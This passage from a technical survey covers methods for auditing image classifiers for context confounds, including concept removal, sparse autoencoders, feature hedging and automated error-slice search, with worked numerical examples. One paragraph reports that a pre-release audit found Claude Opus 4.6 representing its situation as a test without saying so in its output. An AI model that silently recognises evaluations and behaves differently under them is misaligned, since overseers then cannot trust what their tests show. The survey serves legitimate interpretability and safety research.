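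*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) offers another remedy, SPLICE, a projection that hides one concept from linear classifiers while exactly preserving the activations' covariance with another label. It works only if the two directions differ, and it can change activations drastically when they are nearly the same. In the violin example, the directions are (0.9, 1) for hands and (1, 0.9) for violins. Hiding hands while preserving the violin covariance would raise the violin activation to 5.5 for a photograph of a violin alone, although the natural values are 0 and 1.

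### Suppressing directions that nobody has labeled

All these tests require the auditor to name the context first. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, propose suspicious directions using only ordinary class labels. For the class "waterbird", their method works as follows:

1. Take the images that the model classifies as waterbirds, cut them into patches, and express the patches' activations as sums of ten concept vectors, with no negative amounts.
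2. For each waterbird the model missed and each landbird it mistook for a waterbird, take a gradient step on the activations towards the correct label.
3. Record which concepts this step adds or removes.
4. Average two net shares for each concept: how often the step adds it to missed waterbirds, and how often it removes it from false ones. Flag the concept if the result exceeds 0.55.

A missed image of a waterbird still shows the bird, so it probably lacks water. This reasoning could fail when the bird is tiny or half hidden, because the gradient step might then add features of the bird itself.

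Vitry and colleagues then subtracted the flagged concepts from the activations, rescaled the activations to their original overall size, and ran the rest of the network without retraining it. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Edit | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 43.4 |
| Flagged concepts suppressed | 63.8 | 53.8 |
| Same number of random concepts suppressed | 43.7 | 45.4 |

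On Waterbirds, the gain of 17.9 points is good evidence that the flagged directions contributed to the errors. The patches that activated them most showed bamboo for landbirds and waves for waterbirds. Overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. But much of the problem remained. Retraining the last layer with background labels has reached 92.9%, although on a larger network. On CelebA, the results of the random edits varied so much (±17.9 points) that the comparison is inconclusive. The flagged concepts, which included hair shape and eye makeup, correlated only weakly with the gender label.

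The method was less successful on colored digits, where each digit usually had its own color. Suppressing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on which images Vitry and colleagues used for the audit. They suggest that color and shape shared directions. The method also raised false alarms, flagging an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts in networks trained on digits with no color correlation, compared with 2.7 to 5.7 in the biased networks. No concept in the unbiased networks scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have avoided these errors, though it might have missed real confounds.

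Like SpuriVerse, the method starts from mistakes, so it can't find a context that never misleads the model on the auditor's own photographs.

### Activations that no input would produce

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, object that all such edits may produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, so the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. For example, suppose the natural activations for a class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods, including shifting activations by the difference between two averages, moved real networks' activations away from their natural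 distribution.

Changing a network's activations can produce the expected answer by a route that the network never normally uses. Researchers demonstrated this with a small network that recognizes class A through either of two internal units, while a third unit stays silent for every natural example. Adding the average activation difference between A and B to the two kinds of B example turned both into A, which seemed to confirm that this direction carries the concept. For one kind, however, the change worked only through the third unit. In an extended version of the network, the same edit looked harmless in some contexts but produced a third class in others.

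Not every unnatural activation is a problem. If later layers ignore the unusual part, it can't affect the output, and Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. They recommend reporting how far an edit moves the activations and repeating it in different contexts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, automates part of this. It measures an edit's distance from natural activations as

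D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

where a is the edited activation and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural ones. It flags edits with D above 2, and treats a flagged edit as suspect if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. The threshold needs care, because distances grow with the number of dimensions. For 1,000 normally distributed activations, even a natural example typically has a D of about 32, so a threshold of 2 would make sense only on a rescaled measure.

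Another reply is to keep edited activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues penalized the distance between each edited activation and the average of natural examples with the intended properties. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less effective. But they acknowledge that closeness doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden routes.

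For a confounded concept, the choice of natural examples also matters. If nearly all the auditor's violin photographs show hands, even a correct edit that removes only the hands will look unnatural by comparison. A few dozen photographs of violins on tables would be a better reference. If the edited activations resemble those from these photographs and lead to similar violin scores, the objection is much weaker for that edit.

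## Do sparse autoencoders separate a concept from its context?

An auditor must think of hands and collect pictures of them before building a probe for hands or an edit that removes them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that breaks a layer's activations into a sum of directions, and the auditor can search these for anything that looks out of place. An SAE helps with context-confounded concepts only if it separates violins and hands into different directions.

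### How the training works

For one photograph's activations a, the SAE's encoder computes a list f of numbers called latents. Its decoder then uses the latents to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a latent "fires" when its value is above zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so â is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents fire, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

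loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that discourages using many latents at once. Some designs, such as TopK, instead keep only the k largest latents for each input.

Suppose the network has one direction for violins and another for hands. We can hope that a sparse autoencoder will learn a separate latent for each, because a single mixed latent can't accurately reconstruct both a violin on a table and a violin in a player's hands. Two separate latents would reconstruct both accurately, with only one needed for the violin on the table.

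However, the sparsity penalty can also work against separating a concept from its context. Suppose 30 photographs show a violin in a player's hands, 10 show only a violin and 5 show only hands, and the directions for violin and hands have length 1 and are at right angles. With one latent for each, the latent values sum to 30 × 2 + 15 = 75. A third latent halfway between the two directions could reconstruct a violin in hands by itself with a value of √2, which lowers the sum to about 57. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions this problem, giving the example of an SAE that learns a "red triangle" latent alongside "red" and "triangle". A "violin in hands" latent is therefore weak evidence that the network itself has merged the two.

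### One latent for two features

Chanin and colleagues' main subject is a different fault, feature hedging, which occurs when an SAE has too few latents. The simplest case has two features and one latent. Let p be the share of photographs that show a violin alone and q the share that show a violin with hands. The rest show neither, so hands never appear without a violin. The latent's direction l has length 1 and lies at an angle θ from the violin direction towards the hands direction:

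l = cos θ × violin + sin θ × hands

If the encoder and decoder use the same direction and there are no constants, the SAE rebuilds a as (a · l)l, with an error of ‖a‖² − (a · l)². This is sin²θ for a violin alone and 1 − sin 2θ for a violin with hands, so

average error = p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

tan 2θ = 2q / p

A pure violin latent (θ = 0) therefore has the lowest error only if hands never appear at all. The table shows the result for the two sets of probabilities that Chanin and colleagues used.

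| Violin alone | Violin with hands | Best direction (violin, hands) | Error of a pure violin latent | Error of the best latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | (0.96, 0.29) | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 10% | 30% | (0.76, 0.65) | 0.300 | 0.046 |

The second row is closer to a typical confound. Its latent has a value of 1.41 for a violin in hands, 0.76 for a violin on a table and 0.65 for hands alone. An auditor who trusted this latent would conclude that the network barely distinguishes violins from hands, even though the network has a separate direction for each.

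In both cases, adding a sparsity penalty did not move the minimum, because hands appear only where the latent already fires, and mixing them into the latent doesn't make it fire more often. Chanin and colleagues also trained a single-latent SAE with p = 20% and q = 5%. The formula predicts that the second feature's share of the latent will be 0.24 times the first's, and they measured about a quarter.

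Hedging can occur even when two features are only correlated. Chanin and colleagues tested a case where the second feature appeared 20% of the time when the first was present and 10% of the time when it was absent. The latent mixed the two features under a weak penalty but not under a strong one. When the rates were instead 10% with the first feature and 20% without it, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, which a stronger penalty did not remove. A violin latent could similarly weaken whenever a dining table is in view, if violins rarely appear near dining tables. The latent tracked the first feature cleanly at every penalty only when the two features were independent.

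### Why more latents are not a complete answer

With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both the correlated and the anti-correlated features perfectly. But when one feature occurs only with another, extra latents lead to a different fault, feature absorption. For example, a latent for US cities may fail to fire on New York and Detroit because each has its own latent.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
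|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty |
| Worse with | Fewer latents | More latents |
| Requires | Correlated features | A feature that occurs only with another |
| Features with their own latent | One of the two | Both |
| Result | The latent's direction includes some of the other feature | The general latent stays silent when the specific one fires |

In the violin example, absorption would leave a "violin" latent that fires only for violins without hands. A second latent would fire for hands, but its direction would include both hands and violin. If the auditor switched off this "hands" latent, the rebuilt activations would lose the violin too. The violin score would then fall, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it depended on the hands.

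Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. But the small groups behave like narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption against hedging by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs that gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better on several tests than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs.

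Heavier weights on the small groups did better, however, on the test most relevant to confounds. This test takes a probe trained on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always go together, and measures how well switching off a few latents removes the probe's reliance on the unwanted property. Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why this result disagreed with that of a related test, so it is unclear which design an auditor should choose.

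### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They took a trained SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text, so that the added latents were the only planned difference. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. The change in its direction should therefore lie along the new latents' directions. The hedging degree is

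h = average over old latents of (length of the change along the new latents − length of the change along 64 random directions)

Hedging degree fell as the SAEs got wider and was much higher at widths of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero at any width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents.

The steep fall is good evidence that narrow SAEs mix features. The small value that remains at the largest width is harder to interpret. The measure depends on how many latents the researchers add, and rises until they add about 250. New latents also point in directions where real activations vary a lot, so the random directions may be too lenient a comparison. Another reason Chanin and colleagues expect hedging in wide SAEs is that even extremely wide ones still seem to miss features.

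Chanin and colleagues found an example of a hedged latent when they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent responded to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The old latent whose component in the new latent's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files, so the old latent had included some of the attribute's usual context.

An auditor who finds a latent that mixes violins and hands can't tell at first whether the mixing comes from the network or the SAE. Training a wider SAE would help, because if the mixture then splits into two latents, the network probably already had separate directions for the two.

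### How strong a correlation does harm?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences from an artificial grammar. They labeled each of 382,459 training sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They repeated some sentences to control how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations of two small language models, then found the latent that correlated best with each property.

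Scores for probes and for SpADE, an SAE design, held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 in the training data, then declined. Scores for SSAEs, which learn from the differences between paired inputs, held steady up to a correlation of 1.

If a class and its context each appear in half of the photographs, a correlation of 0.5 means that both are present or both are absent in 75% of cases. In the earlier violin example, this is true of hands and violins in 95% of cases, a correlation of 0.9. The correlation between bird type and background in the Waterbirds training images is about 0.87. Both correlations are well above the level at which the probes and SpADE began to fail.

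An SAE's score can also be steady but low. Probes outscored SAEs at correlations up to 0.9, usually by a wide margin, so Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for. However, they think spurious correlations may matter for the best SAE designs only when nearly complete. The sentences they used varied in only four labeled properties, and concepts could be harder to separate in a layer that represents thousands of features.

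Most latents responded to only one property, but information about each property was spread over many latents, so a probe generally needed about ten to reach its best accuracy. If an auditor switches off one "hands" latent and sees no change, most of the network's information about hands may therefore remain.

Latents that seemed specific to one property were less specific when Mueller and colleagues used them to change the activations. They set the best latent for each property to five times its highest natural value and measured the effects on all the properties. In ordinary SAEs with ReLU, the intended effect averaged only 0.25 to 0.31 times the sum of the unintended ones. Each sum covers seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so a typical side effect was roughly 40% as large as the intended effect. TopK SAEs did better, with ratios of 0.45 to 0.84. Some side effects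 may come from the size of the change, which probably produced unnatural activations.

### A latent for hands

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) found a possible confound, similar to the violin example, in Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects in photographs. They trained a TopK SAE on one of its layers and looked at the 64 detected regions that activated each latent most. One latent responded strongly to regions containing hands. It often fired when the model reported a knife or a cell phone, even if the object was absent or hard to make out. Nandigramwar and colleagues say this "suggests" the model might sometimes use a hand as a shortcut.

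People hold knives and phones, so a detector that responded only to blades and screens would also fire on these objects near hands. Firing together therefore doesn't prove that the model relies on hands. The cases without a visible object are better evidence, because they show the context alone. However, Nandigramwar and colleagues don't count these cases or compare them with similarly unclear regions without hands.

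If the SAE had no separate latent for knives, hedging could also add part of the knife direction to the "hands" latent. That latent would then fire for knives whether or not the detector used hands to recognize them.

Even a pure "hands" latent might have no influence on the output. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Arad and colleagues that the latents that detect a concept in the input hardly overlap with those that control it in the output. To show that the model relies on the latent, the auditor would have to suppress it and check whether the knife score falls, using the controls described in the previous section. Nandigramwar and colleagues' software includes a component for such edits, but they don't report testing this latent that way.

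Another control is to train an SAE on an untrained copy of the detector. If this SAE also has a latent for hands, the original latent is weak evidence about what the detector learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found that activity in a dead salmon predicted the emotional content of photographs.

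### Where practice stands

Feature dictionaries are no longer as central to safety research as they were in 2024. Chanin and colleagues cite two comparisons in which SAEs were worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts. In one of them, SAEs were also worse at steering models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was giving SAE research lower priority. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team described a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

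Anthropic's team has made a similar change. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team used to focus on fully explaining networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes investigating unwanted behavior, where a common question is which "contextual factors" drove a model's decision. However, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls SAEs a valuable tool and presents a new variant.

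One alternative describes activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to turn activations into text and another to rebuild the activations from that text. Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, where it revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The method has no fixed dictionary that could be too narrow. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description that mentions hands doesn't show that the model relied on them.

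Other researchers have returned to studying the network's own neurons, which requires no second network. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately and, in a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Part 2* reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in retrained models but usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

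The amount an auditor would have to read is still a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token (a word or part of a word) as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged.

Identifying confounds also depends on what counts as a single function. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and treats these responses as extensions of one function. An auditor looking for absorbed context would want to know whether a hat alone could change the model's answer.

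## Can automated search find confounds nobody listed?

An SAE can have thousands of latents, and someone still has to read them to find the one for hands. Automated search is meant to reduce that work by picking out and naming suspicious contexts. Different methods start from the model's mistakes, the training photographs, the network's weights, or the images the model ranks highest.

### Clustering the mistakes

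Suppose a violin model misses many violins on tables. If a program gathered those mistakes into one group and named it "table", the auditor would have a good clue that the model expects a player. Researchers call such a group an error slice. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search for error slices in three steps:

1. CLIP converts each labeled image into a list of numbers, an embedding, which lies close to the embeddings of texts that describe the image.
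2. A clustering program sorts the images into groups. The probability that an image with embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ belongs to group j is proportional to P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ. A large γ favors groups that share one type of mistake, and a small γ favors groups that look alike.
3. For each group, the program subtracts the average embedding of its most common class from the group's own average. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder.

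In tests on 1,235 tasks with known weaknesses, Domino found 36% of the weaknesses, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Some weaknesses came from rare or mislabeled subclasses rather than context. Where the cause was a correlation, a simpler program that only sorted images by true and predicted label did better than Domino. This makes sense, because a model that relies on hands to recognize violins will miss many violins shown without hands, and sorting puts those misses in one group. Unlike sorting, Domino also suggests names for the context. In natural photographs, it ranked the right name first for 41.0% of the correlation slices and in its top ten for 55.4%.

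Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, take the names from captions instead of a fixed list of phrases. Their method, B2T, captions the images of a class that the model got wrong, extracts common keywords, and scores each one:

keyword score = average CLIP similarity to the wrong images − average CLIP similarity to the correct images

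For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85, while "species" scored close to zero. In ImageNet, B2T found "flower" for ants that the classifier had labeled "bee". The two keywords need different interpretations because the bee concept seems to include flowers, while the waterbird concept includes water, and bamboo merely appears in the pictures without water.

Networks often memorize the exceptions in their training data, which leaves few mistakes there to cluster. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a second network with a strong penalty on large weights to push it towards the easiest cue. On one version of NICO++, this network's training accuracy was 23 percentage points higher on images with the usual context than on the others, compared with a gap of 0.1 points for an ordinary network. FACTS then clusters the images of each class separately. This makes the exceptions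 easier to find, but the model awaiting release may not make the same mistakes as the second network.

### Searching the training photographs

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, examine the training set instead of the model's mistakes. They trained an SAE on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs and used its latents as a dictionary of visual concepts. For each class and latent, the program makes one copy of each photograph without the area where the latent fires and another with only that area. If P is CLIP's confidence in the class, then

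necessity = average of P(whole photograph) / P(photograph without the area)

sufficiency = average of P(area alone) / P(whole photograph)

Latents that score highly on the average of the two, such as one for a sea turtle's shell, count as part of the class, and the rest count as context. The program flags a context as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all the class's contexts. It found that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater, and that necklaces often appear on mannequins. It flagged an average of 2.45 contexts per class.

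The program uses CLIP to determine which features are essential, so if CLIP's own concept of "violin" included hands, the program might count hands as part of the instrument. The cutoff also compares a context only with others in the same class, so it could flag something equally common in every class, such as sky, which would not help a model tell the classes apart.

Flagged contexts describe the photographs rather than the models, so Choi and Lim also looked for their effect on 34 trained models. They grouped test photographs by whether the class's own features were stronger than usual and whether the flagged contexts were. Accuracy was generally highest when both were strong and lower when only the context was weak. This fits with models relying on context, although photographs in unusual settings may also be harder for other reasons.

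### What Precision@10 counts

Researchers usually compare these methods by Precision@10. A benchmark lists the groups of images that break the usual pairing, such as waterbirds on land. For each listed group, the researcher looks at the ten top-ranked images in every group that the method reported and keeps the best match:

Precision@10 = average over listed groups of the highest share of ten images that belong to the listed group

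The table combines figures from *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) with Choi and Lim's figures for their own method. Failure Directions, LADDER and ViG-FACTS are other methods that search a model's errors. The ranges for NICO++ cover three versions with different strengths of correlation.

| Method | Waterbirds | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Failure Directions | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.24–0.27 |
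| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.32–0.54 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.56–0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS | 1.00 | 0.60–0.67 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 0.64–0.69 |
| ConceptScope | 1.00 | 0.73–0.74 |

B2T scored 0.92 on Waterbirds, with no figure for NICO++. Choi and Lim report 0.90 for Domino on Waterbirds, which differs slightly from the other source. The large difference between the benchmarks matters more, because Waterbirds has only two listed groups, one per class, while NICO++ has 30, five for each of its six classes. A nearly perfect score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method can separate several contexts.

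Precision@10 also does not penalize false alarms. FACTS reports 36 groups per class, or 72 across the two Waterbirds classes, and 70 of those can be meaningless without lowering the score. Taking the best match also raises the score that random guessing would get. If a listed group made up a tenth of a class, the average score would be 0.10 for one random set of ten images, but about 0.34 for the best of 36 random sets.

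Precision@10 is a poor measure of recall, because ten correct images give a perfect score even if the listed group contains hundreds. On the NICO++ version with the strongest correlation, FACTS had a Precision@10 of 0.62. When Yenamandra and colleagues took as many top-ranked images as the listed group contained, FACTS recovered only 34% of that group on average, and Domino recovered 15%.

Even that is recall over images in groups somebody had listed. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) defines a more useful measure, the discovery rate, as the share of a model's true blindspots that a method covers. It also defines a false discovery rate, which requires the complete list of blindspots to calculate.

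Three experts defined 21 failure patterns of object detectors, and Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside these patterns with the correct answer so that the list of failures would be complete. Their method, GH-ESD, uses language models to propose conditions under which a detector might fail, then keeps those where errors increase as the images fit the condition better. It reported 102 slices, of which 74% were relevant, and recovered 90% of the patterns. HiBug2, which combines descriptive tags, reported 3,666 slices, of which 36% were relevant, and recovered 71%. A language model judged whether the slices matched the patterns.

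This recall counts failure patterns rather than images, and many of the patterns are not confounds. For example, one pattern is a bicycle partly hidden by a person, which is hard to see. Most of the success came from conditions that a language model proposed from general knowledge. These alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62 on the experts' list, compared with 0.21 for conditions drawn from the images and 0.73 for both together. General knowledge would help much less with an out-of-place confound, such as the fork trigger for "cicada".

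### Links between concepts in the weights

The search can also start inside the network. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what several layers compute from a small number of features. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and decoder directions, which write its effect into later layers. The link from feature s to feature t is

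link = (sum of the decoder directions of s between the two layers) · (encoder direction of t)

Chen and colleagues multiply this by how often the two features fire together, because interference between unrelated features can also produce large links. When they set the ten features most strongly linked to a class to their average values, CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22% across 50 classes. Doing the same to random features did not lower accuracy, so the strong links do seem to affect the model's classifications.

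The program looks for spurious features by searching for strong links between features that seldom fire together in photographs of the class. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it linked graffiti to "freight car" and bird feeders to "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both links. Chen and colleagues show only these two classes and don't measure how many confounds the program misses or wrongly reports.

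The rule also seems unsuitable for very common contexts. A hand feature would fire in nearly every violin photograph, and Chen and colleagues classify a feature as "causal" when the link is strong and joint firing is frequent. The program would therefore accept hands as a proper part of the violin concept.

### Comparing the top-ranked images with the whole set

Another design is for models that rank images by how well they match a text query. Such a model may have no right or wrong answers to cluster. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, check whether the images it ranks highest differ from the rest:

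1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection related to the query.
2. A language model extracts objects, descriptions and settings from the captions, and a clustering program merges those with the same meaning.
3. The model under audit ranks the images for the query.
4. For each extracted item, the program subtracts its frequency in all the captions from its frequency in the captions of the top-ranked images.

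By default, the program reports differences of more than five percentage points whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

The captioning model may be biased too, but Parent and colleagues prove that this need not reverse the result. Let p be the true share of images that show hands. The captions mention hands in a share α of the images that show them and a share β of those that don't. The expected share of captions with hands is then

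αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p

Subtracting this share for the whole collection from the share for the top-ranked images removes the first β, which leaves

expected observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

If the captioning model detects hands better than chance, α is greater than β, so on average the observed difference has the same sign as the true one but is smaller unless detection is perfect.

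In an invented example, half of 2,000 violin photographs show hands, but 80% of the 100 that the model ranks highest do, so the true difference between the two shares is 0.30. The captions mention hands in 60% of the photographs that show them and 5% of the others. The expected share of photographs whose captions mention hands is therefore 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.49 among the top-ranked photographs and 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.325 among all of them. The difference measured from captions is 0.165, or 0.55 × 0.30.

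Chance can still change the sign in a small sample. With k top-ranked images and n in total, Parent and colleagues show that the observed difference is within

ε = √[½(1/k + 1/n) ln(4/δ)]

of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. For the example, with δ = 0.05, ε is 0.152, so the expected difference of 0.165 only just exceeds it. With 20 top-ranked photographs, ε would be 0.33. The bound is cautious, but it gives no guarantee for a difference of five points in samples of this size.

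The proof also assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked images as for the whole collection. Suppose hands appear in half of both, but the top-ranked photographs are close-ups, in which the captions mention visible hands 90% of the time instead of 60%. The shares of captions that mention hands would then be 0.475 and 0.325, a difference of 0.15, although the true difference is zero. An auditor can check the assumption by manually labeling a sample from each set.

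Very common contexts are again hard to detect. If 95% of the violin photographs show hands, the true difference can't exceed five percentage points, even if every top-ranked photograph shows them. The captions in the example would reduce that difference to less than three points, which is below the default threshold.

Parent and colleagues' best evidence comes from a planted bias. They turned a random half of their television photographs grey and used a CLIP model to search them for "expensive". None of the top 20 photographs was grey, which would happen by chance about one time in a million, and the program ranked "black-and-white" as the strongest bias. Because they chose the grey photographs at random, no other difference is likely to explain the result. But this test covered only one bias, which is easy to see and name.

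They also tested natural associations. For the query "person", images of Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top-ranked faces of a model called AIMv2 than in the whole collection. On a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 associations across several models had the same sign as in the first, which suggests that they are not specific to the first collection. Some were much weaker, however, such as the difference for "shirt", which fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

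On Waterbirds, the program extracted frequent terms such as "water" and "forest" from captions of the test images. This shows that the captions mention the backgrounds, but it doesn't show that a model associates those backgrounds with the birds.

In another test, a classifier used 16 items per query to predict which images would rank in the top 5%. Its average AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.79 for a version of Domino. AUC measures how well the items predict the ranking, not how many are confounds, because legitimate features also predict it. Parent and colleagues leave people to decide which associations are harmful. Even a real difference for hands might come from something that appears with them, such as stage lighting, so an auditor would still need edited images to confirm the cause.

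### Finding one artifact in many images

Some high recall figures come from a much easier task than finding unknown confounds. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trained a vision-language model to describe images without class labels. The model wrote 16 descriptions of each image, and CLIP scored how much better each description fitted that image than other images. The model then learned to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions.

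On 29,967 skin photographs, the automated search produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". These described colored calibration patches that appeared beside benign lesions, so a classifier could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. Xiang and colleagues used the phrases to find images with patches, with a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 83.4%. They flagged 6,463 images, which implies that they correctly identified about 6,170 of the roughly 7,400 images with patches.

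This is recall over images with one artifact. If the classifier also relied on rulers and dark corners, and the search missed both, the search's recall over confounds would be one in three. The selection also wasn't fully blind, because Xiang and colleagues used existing patch labels to choose the ten most relevant groups of phrases. An auditor without those labels would have to recognize the descriptions of patches as suspicious among all the others.

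Removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the classifier's reliance on patches. Adding a patch to a malignant lesion that the classifier had recognized made it give the wrong answer 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% afterwards. The remaining errors may be partly due to the about 1,200 images with patches that the search missed.

### Contexts without mistakes or words

Like SpuriVerse, methods that start from errors miss contexts that cause no mistakes in the auditor's data. A few mistakes may not be enough to reveal a context either. If 95% of 400 violin photographs show hands, only 20 don't, and a model that misses half of those makes ten mistakes. A clustering program would have to separate these from mistakes due to blur or poor lighting. Li and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by making its own test images, but it must first propose the context to test.

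Caption-based methods can only find a context that the captions describe. In Choi and Lim's tests, captions often described a dotted pattern only as a "pattern". BLIP-2 captions identified the backgrounds in Waterbirds with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.37, compared with 0.78 for SAE latents. The comparison favors the latents somewhat, because Choi and Lim used labeled images to choose the best latent and its threshold.

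Some contexts have no ordinary name. Two tissue slides from different laboratories could get the same caption even if a network can easily tell their stains apart. In such cases, a record of where each image came from would probably help an auditor more than a better caption.

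## How much does each method find, and at what cost?

Published figures don't allow a simple ranking of methods by how many confounds they find for the money, because researchers report three different quantities as recall, or as something that looks like it.

### Three kinds of recall

confound recall = confounds found / confounds present

image recall = affected images found / affected images

auditor success = auditors who identify the confound / auditors who try

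Suppose a model has learned to associate violins with four contexts. In a large image collection, hands cause 800 mistakes, music stands 100, concert dress 60 and stage lighting 40. A tool that can reveal only the hands finds one of the four contexts, so its confound recall is 25%. It flags all 800 images in which hands caused the mistake, out of 1,000 mistakes in total, so its image recall is 80%. Ten of the twenty auditors who use the tool notice the hands, so its auditor success is 50%.

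Only the first of the three figures shows how many confounds would remain in the released model. Xiang and colleagues report 83.4% for calibration patches in skin photographs, which is image recall for one artifact. Casper and colleagues report 49% for the best tool in their trial of planted triggers, which is auditor success averaged over 12 triggers. Success varied widely between triggers, and no tool revealed the four style triggers. If people only guessed on those four, the best tool averaged about 67% on the other eight. Precision@10, the usual score for automated search, is not one of the three figures.

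The discovery rate in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* combines the first two kinds. A blindspot is a meaningful group of images on which a classifier does much worse than on the rest. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues count a blindspot as found if some of the reported groups consist mainly of its images and those groups together cover most of the blindspot. In their main experiment, "mainly" and "most" both mean at least 80%. The discovery rate is the share of blindspots found, so it depends on these two thresholds.

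### Measured recall and cost

The table puts the methods side by side. "Not measured" marks a missing figure, followed by the nearest substitute where there is one.

| Method | What the auditor must know first | Best measured recall | Usual false alarms | Labor, data and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled benchmark | Every context, as a label | Not measured | Groups that are hard for other reasons | Class and context labels for every test image |
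| Counterfactual pairs | The suspected context | Not measured | Traces of editing, chance differences | 20 to 100 images per context |
| Visual screen of each class | The classes | Not measured (322 features in 233 ImageNet classes) | Not measured for most features | 13 hours per 1,000 classes, 128,000 generated pictures, training photographs |
| Generated images for a suspect class | The class with the fault | 49% of answers right, with 12.5% expected by chance | Not measured | Ten images per class, people to interpret them |
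| Probes and concept vectors | The context, with examples | Not measured | Contexts that only correlate with something the model uses | About 100 labeled images per context |
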